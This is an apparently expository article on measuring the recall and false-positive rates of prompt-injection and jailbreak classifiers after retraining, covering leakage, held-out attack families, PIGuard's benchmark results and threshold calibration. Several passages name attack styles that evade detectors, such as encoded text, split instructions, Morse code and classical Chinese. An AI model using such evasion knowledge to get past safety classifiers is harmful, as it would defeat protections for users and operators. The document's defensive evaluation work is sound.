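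Park and Lee found that the standard correction can fail even for logistic regression, which comes nowhere near fitting a large training set perfectly. They predicted deaths among 9,105 hospital patients from 34 variables. On average, the corrected AUROC was too high by 0.001 with 1,700 training patients and by 0.076 with 170. In the smaller samples, 49% of the resamples produced no usable model. A resample has fewer distinct patients, so the variables are more likely to perfectly separate those who died from those who survived, and ordinary logistic regression then has no finite solution. In simulations, a common type of 95% bootstrap interval contained the true AUROC at most 5% of the time.

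### Two newer estimates for the model trained on everything

Huang's cross-audit projection also starts from the refit model's training score, but estimates the optimism by cross-validation. For each fold, the developer trains a model on the other folds and scores it on both its training data and the held-out fold. The average difference between the two scores estimates the optimism of models trained on (*K* − 1)/*K* of the data. Optimism shrinks as data grow, so the developer multiplies this difference by a factor below 1 before using it to correct the refit model's score. For the classifiers that Huang studied, which minimise a weighted count of errors directly, the factor is ((*K* − 1)/*K*)^(2/3).

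Suppose the refit model misses 1% of its training attacks. In five-fold cross-validation, the models miss 0.9% of their own training attacks and 2.9% of the held-out ones. Multiplying the 2-point difference by 0.86 gives 1.7 points, and adding this to the 1% gives an estimated miss rate of 2.7% for the refit model. A model that fits its training data perfectly causes no special problem here, because the held-out examples are unseen. Near-copies in different folds would still distort the estimate, as they do in ordinary cross-validation.

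Huang's most surprising result is that cross-validation can estimate the error rate for a single class less accurately than the uncorrected training score does. In simulations with 300 examples per class and three features, ten-fold cross-validation estimated the final classifier's false-positive rate with an average error of 3.3 points, compared with 2.8 for the training score and 2.2 for the projection. For the miss rate, the average errors were 1.7, 2.1 and 1.2 points, respectively. Cross-validation had almost no bias, but the trade-off between missed cases and false alarms varies among its models, and may be different again in the final classifier. These differences mostly cancel out in the weighted total of the two rates, but developers of safety classifiers report recall and false-positive rates separately, so they can't rely on that.

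The right factor depends on how fast optimism shrinks as the sample size *n* grows. It is (*K* − 1)/*K* for many classical models but unknown for complex modern ones. Huang suggests the square root of (*K* − 1)/*K* as a compromise. With ten folds, this should leave an error of at most about 5% of the original optimism if that optimism shrinks no faster than 1/*n*.

Park and Lee do without resampling altogether. Fitting pulls the score of each training example towards its correct label, and they undo the pull:

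adjusted score = fitted score + *λ* × (predicted probability − label).

The label is 1 for an attack and 0 for a harmless prompt, so the adjustment lowers the scores of attacks and raises those of harmless prompts. *λ* comes from the fitted model and grows with the number of features per example. The adjusted scores are used as estimates of scores on new data. On the hospital data with 170 patients, the AUROC from these scores was too high by 0.012, compared with 0.076 for the bootstrap.

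This version works only when the features have a nearly normal distribution or one of a few other special forms. Park and Lee have a more general version for logistic regression with a ridge penalty. It removes each example's influence on its own prediction and estimates log loss, which heavily penalizes confident mistakes. In seven tests on hospital and diabetes data, its 95% intervals contained the fitted model's true log loss 94.8% to 96.1% of the time, and computing an interval took less than a thousandth of a second.

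A linear probe trained as a penalised logistic regression is a model of this kind, so a developer could in principle compute a valid interval for a refit probe's log loss without reserving any data. The interval would not apply to recall at a particular threshold. It also assumes that the examples are independent and come from one distribution, and 500 variations on one template are not independent. No such formula is available for a fine-tuned language model.

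### What a refit does to each kind of optimism

Retraining doesn't remove the optimism from choosing among candidates. If 20 versions all have a true recall of 80% and the developer publishes the best measured result, 83.7%, a refit with the winner's settings still starts from 80%. The extra training data may add half a point, which would bring recall to only 80.5%. Varma and Simon note that training on less data lowers the estimate and selection raises it, so the two biases can partly cancel. But their sizes are unrelated, and here the upward bias is about seven times as large.

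Repeated testing on the same test set also makes the published score optimistic, and refitting the model on all the data does not remove that optimism.

Retraining on the test set adds optimism from fitting to every later score on that set. This matters most when the developer chooses among several refit models, because picking the one with the best score on the old test set would favour whichever model had memorised it most thoroughly. The next version of the classifier has the same problem if its training data include the old test attacks. A team that has always compared versions on one benchmark would see the score jump after the first such refit and could easily mistake the jump for progress.

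## Near-duplicates of the test attacks

A refit model has trained on the old test attacks and on every near-copy of them in the developer's collection. Critics of the practice call this leakage, while defenders reply that a safety classifier is supposed to catch near-copies of known attacks. They are often talking about different situations:

- Near-copies are on both sides of the evaluation split. The evaluated model has trained on attacks almost identical to the ones in its test, so its score is too high as an estimate for unfamiliar attacks.
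- Near-copies of the test attacks enter training only at the refit. The earlier score is as valid as it was before, but the old test set can no longer measure the new model in the same way.
- Future attackers send near-copies of known attacks. Training on the known ones then gives real protection, which a score from held-out families leaves out.

All three can apply to one classifier. In the invented example, the 98% from the random split is inflated as a measure of recall on new families, but the 80% from leave-one-family-out testing is not. Retraining on all 40 families changes neither figure but improves protection against those families.

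### Near-copies on both sides of the split

*Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3* (Akhi, 2026) compares the two kinds of split on 5,441 synthetic prompts. Most of them combine one of 12 task templates, one of 48 short documents and an inserted instruction, either harmful or harmless. Akhi fine-tuned DeBERTa-v3, a small language model from Microsoft, to tell harmful instructions from harmless ones. On a random tenth of the training pool, accuracy was 100.0% with all three random seeds. It fell to 75.5% on prompts with new documents, new wording and three types of attack that were missing from training: encoded text, instructions split across variables, and attacks in other languages. A rule that flags every prompt would have scored 66.0% on this second test.

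In the random split, 70.1% of the test prompts shared their first 50 characters with a training prompt. But copied wording explains little of the drop in recall. In repeat runs, the classifier caught every test attack of the types it had trained on, even though the documents and the attack wording were new. Among the withheld types, it caught 88.1% of the split instructions and only 18.2% of the encoded ones. If Akhi had removed the shared openings from the random split, recall would probably have stayed close to 100%.

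Fomin found a similar gap on public data. With ordinary five-fold cross-validation, probes on four language models had an AUROC of at least 0.996. When Fomin left out one dataset at a time, the AUROC fell to between 0.829 and 0.920, a drop of 8.0 to 16.5 points. Six of the datasets contain only attacks and five contain only harmless prompts, so a probe can classify most prompts correctly by recognising the style of the dataset they come from. That style is easy to recognise, since a simple classifier identified the correct dataset from the model's activations 89.1% of the time.

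Copied attacks can't explain this gap, because Fomin found no attack in more than one dataset. About a tenth of the prompts had an exact duplicate in another dataset, but all of those were harmless. Style may not be the full explanation either. When Fomin removed 14 features that seemed to depend on particular datasets, the AUROC barely changed, so Fomin doesn't claim that they caused the gap. Part of the gap may also come from how the lower figure is calculated. It pools the scores of many separate probes, so an attack scored by one probe may be compared with a harmless prompt scored by another on a different scale.

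The result also depends on what the developer leaves out. AdvBench and HarmBench are similar collections of plain harmful requests. The probes caught 71.1% of the requests when Fomin left out one collection at a time, but 44.6% when Fomin left out both. A held-out dataset can therefore still closely resemble data in the training set. Similar training data doesn't always help, though. On a dataset of attacks hidden in emails, accuracy rose by 9.9 points after Fomin also removed the two other datasets of hidden instructions.

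Zizzo, Cornacchia and colleagues at IBM removed duplicates within and between datasets before training several classifiers for *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (2025). Recall was still lower on datasets that the classifiers had never trained on. It fell from 91.7% to 74.7% for BERT, an older language model, from 96.3% to 91.0% for DeBERTa, and from 61.8% to 39.6% for a random forest whose only input was which words were present.

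The two test sets weren't equally hard, so unfamiliarity doesn't fully explain those differences. Meta's Llama Guard 2, which the IBM team had not trained, also did worse on the second set (49.7% against 73.3% on the first). A detector from the security company ProtectAI did much better on the second set (55.1% against 21.7%). The second set also had only 376 attacks.

Some classifiers still detect nearly all attacks from a family left out of training. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (Nayan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) describes a detector for attempts to make a chatbot reveal its developer's hidden instructions. The detector checks single prompts, and it also links each query in a session to the most similar earlier one and classifies the pattern of links. When Nayan and colleagues left out each attack family in turn, mean recall was 99.98%, probably because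 attackers send many related queries in every family. Recall was between 91.1% and 100% in the main tests on mixed traffic, so the leave-one-family-out test was probably easier.

### How to find near-duplicates

Developers can't compare 20,000 attacks by hand, so they need an automatic measure of similarity. Narendra (2026) used two such measures in *ESLD (External Surrogate Latent Defense)* before testing a probe that reads a guard model's activations.

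One is 13-gram containment. A 13-gram is a run of 13 consecutive words in text that has been lowercased and split at spaces. Narendra compared each dataset with all the others of its class (attack or harmless) and counted the prompts that shared at least one 13-gram with them. This works well for templates. A 200-word role-play template contains 188 13-grams, and replacing its last ten words with a new request leaves 178 intact.

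It doesn't work for short prompts. A request of eight words has no 13-gram at all, so even two identical copies would not count as a match. Paraphrases also escape it. Narendra therefore used a language model called MPNet to turn each prompt into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured the angle between vectors. For two vectors *a* and *b*,

cosine similarity = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|).

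The result is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction and close to 0 if the prompts are unrelated. For each prompt, Narendra found the most similar one in the other datasets, counting a similarity of 0.85 or more as a strong paraphrase and 0.70 as a looser match in topic.

Narendra admitted a dataset only if at most 5% of its prompts had a match on the 13-gram measure and at most 5% had a strong paraphrase. The 14 datasets in the study were well within these limits, with no more than 0.07% and 0.87% respectively. AdvBench and HarmBench failed because about 15% of AdvBench's prompts and 10% of HarmBench's had a strong paraphrase elsewhere, although AdvBench had few 13-grams in common with other datasets. This fits Fomin's finding that the two are closely related. Narendra also excluded WildJailbreak as borderline, although its 3.5% was within the limit.

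In the tests, Narendra left out one attack dataset and one harmless dataset at the same time, so a probe couldn't recognise the harmless prompts by a style it knew from training. The average of recall and the share of harmless prompts passed was 77% to 84% for direct attacks and 91% to 92% for attacks hidden in documents. Narendra did not run the same probes on a random split, so we can't tell how much higher the scores would have been with near-copies in the test.

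Both measures can miss a family of attacks that use the same method but different text. Two requests in the same encoding may have no words in common, and the vectors of two gibberish strings mean little. A record of where each attack came from is more reliable, if the developer has one. The 0.85 and the 5% are conventions, and nobody has shown that they mark the point where copies begin to inflate a score. A developer can check for inflation directly by comparing recall on the test attacks that have a close match in training with recall on those that don't.

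### Near-copies that arrive only with the refit

Suppose a developer has cleaned the split of near-duplicates and measured a score of 80% on unfamiliar attack families. The developer then retrains the classifier on all the data, including the held-out families. The 80% is still a valid result because the test was finished before the retraining. But the new model has trained on those families, so testing it on the same attacks would measure how well it handles familiar families, not unfamiliar ones.

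Adding very few examples of an attack type to the training data can change what a test measures. In another of Akhi's experiments, the classifier again trained without encoded and split attacks, and its accuracy on a test of those attacks and harmless prompts was 66.7%. Akhi then moved 24 of the attacks, or 5% of them, into training and tested on the rest. Accuracy rose to 96.5%. None of the remaining test prompts had been in training, so 96.5% is a fair score for types of attack that the classifier has trained on, but not for types that are new to it.

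A developer can train on a family of attacks or use it to test how the classifier handles unfamiliar families, but not both. Holding back a few prompts from every family allows a proper test of the retrained model, but only on known families. Testing that model on an unfamiliar family requires leaving out every attack in the family, so the deployed classifier has no training against it.

How much a refit changes the classifier also depends on the data it adds. When Akhi trained on a quarter, half or all of the original training set, accuracy on the whole test, including the withheld types, was 76.2%, 72.0% and 75.5%. Adding more prompts of the same types made no consistent difference, but adding 24 prompts of the missing types made a very large one. Refitting should therefore change little after a random split, but may greatly improve recall on the missing families after a split by family.

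If the test set is a public benchmark, retraining on it also makes later comparisons unfair. Anyone who uses the benchmark to compare the released classifier with its competitors will unknowingly favor a model that was trained on the test attacks.

### PIGuard and the BIPIA benchmark

Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, investigated such a case among prompt injection detectors, which screen what an AI agent's tools return, such as emails, calendar entries and bank records. Liu tested fifteen detectors on three benchmarks. BIPIA hides instructions in emails, tables and answers to programming questions. AgentDojo simulates an agent that handles office work, travel, banking and team chat, and τ-bench simulates customer service for a shop and an airline.

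For the two agent benchmarks, Liu made the test data by replaying the correct tool calls that come with each task, without running a language model. The outputs from the unmodified environment are harmless by construction. Liu then planted attacks in the environment, repeated the calls and labelled an output as an attack if it differed from the clean version. τ-bench has no place for attacks, so Liu took some from a fourth collection, InjecAgent, and added them to product names, which a seller on an online marketplace could write. To compare detectors fairly, Liu set each one's threshold so that it flagged 1% of the harmless inputs in the benchmark.

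PIGuard, a detector from 2025, caught 95.1% of the attacks in BIPIA, more than any other detector, but only 2.1% of those in AgentDojo, where it came thirteenth. At its default threshold it caught nearly three-quarters of the AgentDojo attacks, but with far more false alarms. An earlier comparison of nine open detectors relied on BIPIA and concluded that PIGuard was effective against hidden instructions.

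PIGuard's developers have published their training data, so Liu could search them for the BIPIA benchmark, using the first 80 characters of every attack and the first 120 characters of every clean document. The training data contain 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs, some with attacks and some without. BIPIA's creators divided the attacks into a training half and a test half.

| Part of BIPIA | Found in PIGuard's training data |
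|---|---|
| Training half, text attacks | 87% (65 out of 75) |
| Training half, code attacks | 12% (6 out of 50) |
| Test half, all attacks | 0% (none out of 125) |
| Clean emails | 31% |
| Clean code documents | 22% |
| Clean tables | 0.3% |

On this evidence, PIGuard's developers kept to the benchmark's own split. PIGuard's 95.1% score is also from the test half alone, and would have been 97.9% with both halves. So leaving out the attacks PIGuard had trained on lowered its score by less than three points, whereas moving to AgentDojo lowered it by 93. According to Liu, the two halves of BIPIA have the same origin and their attacks go into the same kinds of documents. A test can therefore contain no exact copies of the training attacks and still closely resemble the training data. Liu's search could also have missed paraphrases, so the true overlap may be larger.

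The InjecAgent attacks can be used to test more directly whether training on an attack's text helps. PIGuard's training data include 53 of the 62 InjecAgent instructions, but as short prompts with a general task sentence, not inside tool outputs. In τ-bench, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs containing one of those 53 instructions and 55.8% of the outputs containing one of the other nine. Training on an attack's text therefore gave PIGuard no visible advantage when the same text appeared in a new setting.

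Nine instructions is a small sample. PIGuard caught 52.7% of all 584 attacks in τ-bench, which implies that only about 95 of them used an unfamiliar instruction. Even if those 95 were independent, the result would be compatible with an advantage of about seven points for the familiar instructions. Outputs with the same instruction are not independent, so the advantage could be larger. But the comparison makes it unlikely that familiarity with the attack strings explains a score as high as 95%.

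Liu concludes that the form of the training inputs matters more than the attack strings, and results from a second detector support this. Horizon-Labs trained its detector on attacks planted in documents and tool outputs, and Liu searched five of its public training datasets and found nothing from BIPIA, AgentDojo or InjecAgent. The detector still had the highest recall on both agent benchmarks, 82.2% on AgentDojo and 100.0% on τ-bench, but only 37.7% on BIPIA. Only these two detectors have enough public training data to check, and they differ in more than their data, so the conclusion is plausible but not proven.

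A developer retraining a classifier should add the old test attacks in the form the deployed classifier will receive. A list of bare attack strings may do little to improve a classifier that screens tool outputs.

### When a few examples block many variants

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) had earlier found that a classifier can improve a great deal from a single example of an attack strategy. They took one successful attack from each of six jailbreak strategies. A language model then wrote up to 1,000 imitations per strategy, each with a different harmful request, and they fine-tuned Llama Guard 2 on the imitations and on ordinary user prompts. They adjusted the threshold so that the system refused no more often than before.

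The success rate of the attacks fell by 99.6% on new requests that used the same strategies. Peng and colleagues also prepared altered versions of each strategy, which were not in the training data. For example, one strategy hid a harmful request in an unfinished table or computer program, and the altered version used an unfinished paragraph. Another used simple ciphers, and the altered version used Morse code. The success rate of the altered versions fell by 93.6%. Both figures are relative reductions in the success rate, not recall, so an altered attack that used to work half the time would still work about 3% of the time.

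Most of the benefit came from the imitations. When the developer only repeated the single example, 12% of the attacks in the two tests still succeeded, compared with about 1.3% after training on 1,000 imitations. Peng and colleagues also tried filters that match fixed patterns of text, which worked well on the original strategies but lost much more of their effect on the altered ones than the fine-tuned classifier did.

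Differences in the data probably explain some of the contrast with PIGuard. Peng and colleagues trained and tested on the same kind of input, a complete jailbreak prompt for a chatbot, whereas PIGuard was trained on short prompts and tested on attacks in product names. PIGuard's training data also contained only 111 prompts for the 53 InjecAgent instructions, or about two for each, while Peng and colleagues used 1,000 for each attack strategy. Together, the studies suggest that training on an attack helps against its variants if the developer supplies many variations and the setting stays the same.

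Peng and colleagues did not hold out a whole attack strategy, so their study does not estimate how well a classifier handles new families of attacks. They also fixed the altered versions in advance, and those are easier for a classifier to handle than attacks adapted to it.

Two studies from 2026 confirm the benefit for known families. Akhi repeated the experiment with 24 added examples but took them from only some of the templates. The classifier then caught every test attack, even though these attacks shared no components with the added examples. Its recall also rose from 23.3% to 96.0% on kinds of encoding that were not in the dataset, such as binary, but it began to flag most harmless text in those encodings too.

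In the other study, Ming and colleagues took the classifier from a Sangfor product in use, retrained it for six new threats in turn, and tested every version on all six. They report F1, which combines recall with precision (the share of flagged inputs that are attacks).

| Threat, in order of training | F1 of the first version | F1 just before training on this threat | F1 just after |
|---|---|---|---|
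| Requests in classical Chinese | 72.7 | 72.7 | 96.7 |
| Misinformation about territory | 21.6 | 24.6 | 99.0 |
| Misinformation about physical harm | 61.0 | 70.0 | 99.2 |
| Help with gambling | 52.4 | 60.0 | 98.6 |
| Role-play | 84.1 | 87.3 | 98.4 |
| Requests in mathematical symbols | 58.0 | 68.7 | 97.0 |

For the last five threats, training on the earlier ones raised the average F1 from 55 to 62. Training on the threat itself raised it to 98. This is close to a leave-one-family-out experiment on a real product. Training on other families helped somewhat, but training on the same family helped far more. The low scores probably exaggerate the problem, because Sangfor chose these threats after they had got past the deployed version, which excluded any new threats the classifier already caught.

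Ming and colleagues also checked whether the classifier had simply adapted to Sangfor's own data. They reproduced a published attack for each of the three jailbreak techniques and kept these attacks out of training. Over the relevant round, F1 rose from 74.8 to 94.0 on the classical Chinese attack, from 88.6 to 98.0 on the role-play attack and from 77.3 to 92.4 on the attack using mathematical symbols.

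None of this helps if the developer doesn't notice the new family. Ming and colleagues compared their system with AdaptiveGuard, which retrains when it detects unusual-looking prompts. The two kinds of misinformation looked like ordinary text, so AdaptiveGuard never retrained on them. Its F1 score for misinformation about territory was 18.8.

### Recall on a mixture of known and new families

A developer who wants one number for future recall has to combine two. Let *u* be the share of future attacks that come from families missing from the refit model's training data. Then

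recall = (1 − *u*) × recall on known families + *u* × recall on new families.

In the invented example, the random split gave 98% on new prompts from known families. Real attackers will probably change the templates a little more than the random split did, so suppose that the refit model catches 97% of their variants. Suppose also that it catches 80% of attacks from new families, as the leave-one-family-out test suggests. If 70% of future attacks are variants and 30% come from new families, recall is

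0.7 × 97% + 0.3 × 80% = 91.9%.

The classifier misses 8.1% of all the attacks. The new families account for 6.0 of those 8.1 percentage points, or about 74% of the misses, although they make up 30% of the attacks.

| Share of attacks from new families | Recall if the classifier catches 80% of them | Recall if it catches 50% of them |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 97.0% | 97.0% |
| 10% | 95.3% | 92.3% |
| 30% | 91.9% | 82.9% |
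| 50% | 88.5% | 73.5% |
| 100% | 80.0% | 50.0% |

People who quote the score from a random split implicitly assume that *u* is zero, and people who quote only the score from held-out families assume that it is 100%. Neither value is likely over a whole month of traffic, though adaptive attackers can push *u* towards 100% for the attacks that matter most.

Published test sets also involve an implicit choice of *u*. In Akhi's test, the withheld types made up 60% of the attacks. The classifier caught all the attacks of known types and about 45% of the others, for an overall recall of about 67%. If the withheld types had been 10% of the attacks, its recall would have been 94.5%.

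A developer can estimate *u* from past incidents by checking, for each confirmed attack, whether its family was already in the training data of the version deployed at the time. But the records contain mostly attacks that the classifier caught, so the worse it is on new families, the rarer they appear. With a true share of 30% and the recall figures above, new families would make up 26% of the attacks caught. If the classifier caught only half of the attacks from new families, they would make up 18%. User reports and searches through unflagged traffic can partly correct this underestimate.

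Recall on new families is also uncertain because it varies so much between families. When Fomin left out each of the six attack-only datasets in turn, recall on the missing dataset ranged from 42.8% to 98.9%, with a standard deviation of 21 points. If two new families of equal size make up the 30% in the example and vary as much as Fomin's datasets did, their average recall has a standard deviation of about 15 points, which gives overall recall a standard deviation of about 4.5 points. Overall recall could easily be 87% or 96% instead of 91.9%, even if the developer has estimated *u* correctly.

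### Leaving out one hospital at a time

Medical researchers have a similar problem when they build a model from the records of several hospitals and want to know how it will do in another one. A common design is internal-external cross-validation. With ten hospitals, it works as follows:

1. Train a model on nine hospitals and test it on the tenth.
2. Repeat this until each hospital has been the test hospital once.
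3. Combine the ten results, and report how much they vary as well as their average.
4. Train the final model on all ten hospitals and publish it.

Each test uses a hospital outside the training set, but all the data come from one study, so the method is called internal-external cross-validation. The final model is refit on all the data and has no score of its own. Researchers use the ten results to estimate how well it would perform in an eleventh hospital. It will probably do better than those results on new patients at the original ten, because it has trained on records from those hospitals. In the same way, a refit safety classifier should do better on its known attack families than the leave-one-family-out score suggests.

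The variation between hospitals matters because the next hospital is a single place and not an average. Fomin's leave-one-dataset-out test has nearly the same design, so we can make the same calculation for its six attack-only datasets. Their average recall is 73%. If a seventh dataset came from the same population, a rough 95% range for recall on it would be

73 ± 2.57 × 21 × √(1 + 1/6),

or from about 14% up to the maximum of 100%. Six datasets are too few for a precise answer, but more would not narrow the range very much. With 40 families, an average of 80% and the same spread, the average would be accurate to within about seven points, while the range for the next family would still run from about 37% to 100%.

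The comparison with medicine is limited because people write new attacks to defeat the classifier, and because attack families are harder to separate than hospitals. If a developer treats two versions of one template as separate families, each will be in the training data when the other is the test, and average recall across folds will move closer to recall on known families. Checking for near-duplicates across families before choosing the folds reduces this risk.

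## Setting the alarm threshold after retraining

A published recall and false-positive rate describe a classifier at one threshold, which the developer chose for the evaluated model. The retrained model's scores may be on a slightly different scale, so at the same threshold it can flag more or fewer inputs than the published figures imply, even if it is just as good at telling attacks from harmless prompts.

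Some standard software carries a threshold over in this way. According to *Tuning the decision threshold for class prediction*, a guide from the widely used Python library scikit-learn, the library's threshold tuner runs five-fold cross-validation by default. It then retrains the classifier on the entire training set, which scikit-learn's *TunedThresholdClassifierCV* documentation also gives as the default. The retrained model therefore uses a threshold that was chosen using five other models.

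### The same ranking with twice the false alarms

Suppose the evaluated model's scores are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, around a mean of 0 for harmless prompts and 5.14 for attacks. A threshold of 3.09 then flags 0.1% of harmless prompts and 98% of attacks. The refit model ranks all inputs in the same order, but its scores are either all 8% larger or all 8% smaller.

| Model | Threshold | False-positive rate | Recall |
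|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluated model | 3.09 | 0.10% | 98.0% |
| Refit model, scores 8% larger | 3.09 | 0.21% | 98.9% |
| Refit model, scores 8% smaller | 3.09 | 0.04% | 96.3% |
| Refit model, scores 8% larger | 3.34 | 0.10% | 98.0% |
| Refit model, scores 8% smaller | 2.84 | 0.10% | 98.0% |

The AUROC is the same in every row because it depends only on how the scores rank the prompts. But at the old threshold, the first refit model raises about 2,100 false alarms per million harmless prompts instead of 1,000, and the second misses almost twice as many attacks as the evaluated model.

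Retraining can easily change the scale of a classifier's scores. Neural networks often give more extreme scores when they train for longer, and a refit on more data may involve longer training. A new random seed can also change the scale.

Different models can need very different thresholds for the same false-positive rate. In *Confidently Wrong*, Biswas (2026) set thresholds for two versions of Prompt Guard 2, Meta's detector for planted instructions, so that each flagged 1% of the same harmless prompts. The threshold was 0.004 for the version with 86 million parameters and 0.021 for the version with 22 million. Retraining one model should usually change the scale of its scores less than that.

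### Why the training data can't set the threshold

If the developer chooses a new threshold by running the refit model on the harmless prompts they already have, the threshold will be too low, because the model has trained on those prompts and training pushed their scores down. For example, if the standard deviation of those scores is 0.9 while that of new harmless prompts is 1, a developer aiming for 0.1% false alarms will set the threshold at 2.78 and get 0.27%. Choosing the threshold by recall on the training attacks makes it too high, because those attacks score higher than new ones.

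*Predictive inference with the jackknife+* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes between how stable a model's predictions are on new inputs and how stable they are on its training data when one training example is removed. Take a classifier that judges each prompt by its ten nearest neighbours among 20,000 training examples. Removing a random example has only a 1 in 2,000 chance of changing a new prompt's neighbours. But each training example is among its own nearest neighbours, so removing it always changes the neighbours used to score it. A model can therefore be very stable on new inputs while its scores on its training data are misleading.

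### Pooling scores from cross-validation

The developer can instead pool the harmless examples' out-of-fold scores from cross-validation and set the refit model's threshold at the value that 0.1% of those scores exceed. This avoids the problem with training scores and uses all the data.

A threshold set on the pooled fold scores works for the refit model if all the models score prompts on the same scale. Suppose four of five fold models match the refit model, but the fifth gives scores that are 20% larger. The fifth model then contributes a disproportionate share of the highest pooled scores, which raises the threshold to 3.29. At that threshold, the refit model flags only 0.05% of harmless prompts, and its recall is 96.8% instead of 98%. A developer can spot this problem by computing a separate threshold for each fold. If the five thresholds are close together, the right threshold for the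 refit model is probably close to them too, though nobody has checked.

Barber and colleagues show what can go wrong in the worst case. They study methods that predict a number and give an interval that should contain the true value with probability 1 − *α*. The traditional method, the jackknife, records each example's error in leave-one-out cross-validation. It then trains a model on all the data and uses the recorded errors to set the width of the interval around that model's prediction. Like pooling, it applies errors from the partial models to the refit model.

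The jackknife has no guarantee without an assumption about stability. Barber and colleagues construct a case in which its intervals never contain the true value by choosing a training algorithm whose models are always less accurate with *n* examples than with *n* − 1. Ordinary least squares comes close to this when there are about as many examples as features, which is where the error peaked in the earlier example with 120 features.

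### Jackknife+ and CV+

Barber and colleagues get a guarantee by keeping the partial models and using them for prediction. In the jackknife+, each of the *n* models predicts the new value, and the method adds and subtracts that model's error on its left-out example to get an upper and a lower end. The interval runs from a low quantile of the lower ends to a high quantile of the upper ends. CV+ does the same with *K* fold models, which takes far less computation.

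The jackknife+ interval contains the true value with probability at least 1 − 2*α*. For CV+ the guarantee is weaker by at most

2(1 − 1/*K*)/(*n*/*K* + 1),

which is tiny when there are few folds and many examples. The factor of two is a worst case that Barber and colleagues prove they can't remove, but in practice both methods usually come close to the target of 1 − *α*.

*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) states the two conditions. The training algorithm must ignore the order of the examples, which rules out always training on the newest prompts last. The old and new data must also be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally probable. Independent draws from one distribution are exchangeable, but last year's attacks are not exchangeable with attacks designed to beat this year's classifier.

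Hennhöfer and Preisach (2024), in *Leave-One-Out-, Bootstrap- and Cross-Conformal Anomaly Detectors*, adapt these methods to alarms. For a new input, their version of CV+ computes

*p* = (1 + number of harmless examples that score at least as high as the new input) / (*n* + 1),

where each comparison uses the fold model that did not train on the harmless example. The detector flags the input if *p* is at most *α*. In their second version, a refit model scores the new input while the harmless examples keep their out-of-fold scores, so this is the pooling method from above.

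Hennhöfer and Preisach don't claim a strict guarantee for either version. The factor-of-two argument seems to apply to the first version, since it uses only pairs of scores from a model that trained on neither input. If it does, the false-positive rate would be at most 0.204% with 200,000 exchangeable harmless prompts, five folds and *α* = 0.1%. The argument doesn't cover the refit version.

The two versions performed much alike in the paper's experiments, which used three anomaly detectors on eight data sets. The target was for at most 10% of flagged inputs to be harmless. Only one result clearly exceeded it, at 18.9%, from a refit model with a threshold set using bootstrap samples. The version that kept the bootstrap models had 7.6% on the same data. Reusing all the data helped greatly when data were scarce. On a data set of 223 records, one detector caught 7% of the anomalies with a separate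 calibration set, 59% with ten retained fold models and 58% with a refit model.

The CV+ guarantee does not apply to the refit model, because CV+ uses only the fold models. To rely on the guarantee, a developer would have to run all *K* fold models on every prompt. Even then, the probability in the guarantee is an average over possible training sets, so the fold models from a particular training set could do worse.

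### Harmless traffic collected after training

A developer with a running product can more simply collect harmless prompts after the refit and score them with the refit model. These scores are on the right scale because they come from the refit model, and fitting does not affect them because the model has not trained on these prompts. *Conformal Anomaly Detection in Python* (2026) calls a separate calibration set the clearest route to a guarantee that holds for small samples.

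For a target of 0.1% with 100,000 harmless prompts, the developer sets the threshold at the 100th highest score. If future harmless prompts are exchangeable with these, the expected false-positive rate is at most 0.1%, not twice that. The rate for this particular threshold will probably be between 0.08% and 0.12%. The method needs at least 999 prompts for this target. With exactly 999, the threshold is the highest score, which is a poor choice because there is a 13.5% chance that the true rate is more than twice the target.

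Measuring the rate at a threshold that is already fixed takes similar numbers. If the true rate is 0.1%, about 100 of 100,000 harmless prompts will be flagged. The standard error is

√(0.001 × 0.999 / 100,000) = 0.0001,

or 0.01 percentage points, so the 95% interval again runs from about 0.08% to 0.12%. With 10,000 prompts and ten false alarms it would run from 0.05% to 0.18%. These figures assume independent prompts. If false alarms come in groups of five because users resend rejected prompts, the standard error with 100,000 prompts is 0.022 points. The developer should also use a second batch for measuring, because a threshold chosen on the first batch gives 0.1% on that batch by construction.

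A developer can do all this before launch, because the refit model can score live traffic without blocking anything, as Anthropic's production system did during the month in which it would have refused 0.05% of requests. The developer can then use the refit model's own false-positive rate instead of the published one. Recall on new attacks still has to be inferred from other models or older attacks, because nobody can collect future attacks in advance. False-positive rates also seem to carry over better between settings. Liu found a rank correlation between two agent benchmarks of 0.67 for false positives and only 0.28 for recall.

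### Unlabelled attacks in the traffic

Real traffic contains some unlabelled attacks. Suppose 50 of the 100,000 prompts are attacks and the refit model flags 49 of them at the correct threshold. A developer who assumes every prompt is harmless will count about 149 false alarms and report a rate of 0.15% instead of the true 0.10%.

If the developer uses the same traffic to choose the threshold, the error goes the other way. Attacks now take up almost half of the 100 highest scores, so the threshold rises from 3.09 to 3.28. The true false-positive rate falls to 0.05%, and recall drops from 98% to 96.8%. Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, prove that contamination has this effect whenever attacks tend to score higher than harmless inputs. If *n*₀ is the number of harmless inputs, *n*₁ the number of attacks and *m* the average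 share of those attacks at or below the threshold, the false-positive rate is at most

*α* − (1 − *α* − *m*) × *n*₁/(*n*₀ + 1).

In the example this gives 0.052%. The contamination therefore lowers recall without causing extra false alarms. The developer could easily miss this, because users complain about blocked requests but attackers don't report their successes.

Deleting the highest-scoring prompts without reading them is a bad fix because it removes harmless prompts too. If the developer deletes the top 100 and recalculates the threshold, the false-positive rate rises to about 0.15%. Bashari and colleagues recommend having people label the highest-scoring inputs and removing only the confirmed attacks, which here means reading perhaps 150 of the 100,000 prompts. Attacks with low scores stay in the data, but they hardly affect the threshold.

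### What happens when the traffic changes

New traffic can calibrate the threshold only if it resembles the traffic the classifier will face. Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Beyond AUROC* with four jailbreak detectors that read a language model's internal signals and a simpler text-based detector. They kept each detector fixed and set its threshold to flag 5% of prompts from Dolly, a curated set of instructions. At that threshold, one of the detectors, MTK, flagged between 11.6% and 27.2% of prompts that real users had sent to chatbots, depending on the language model.

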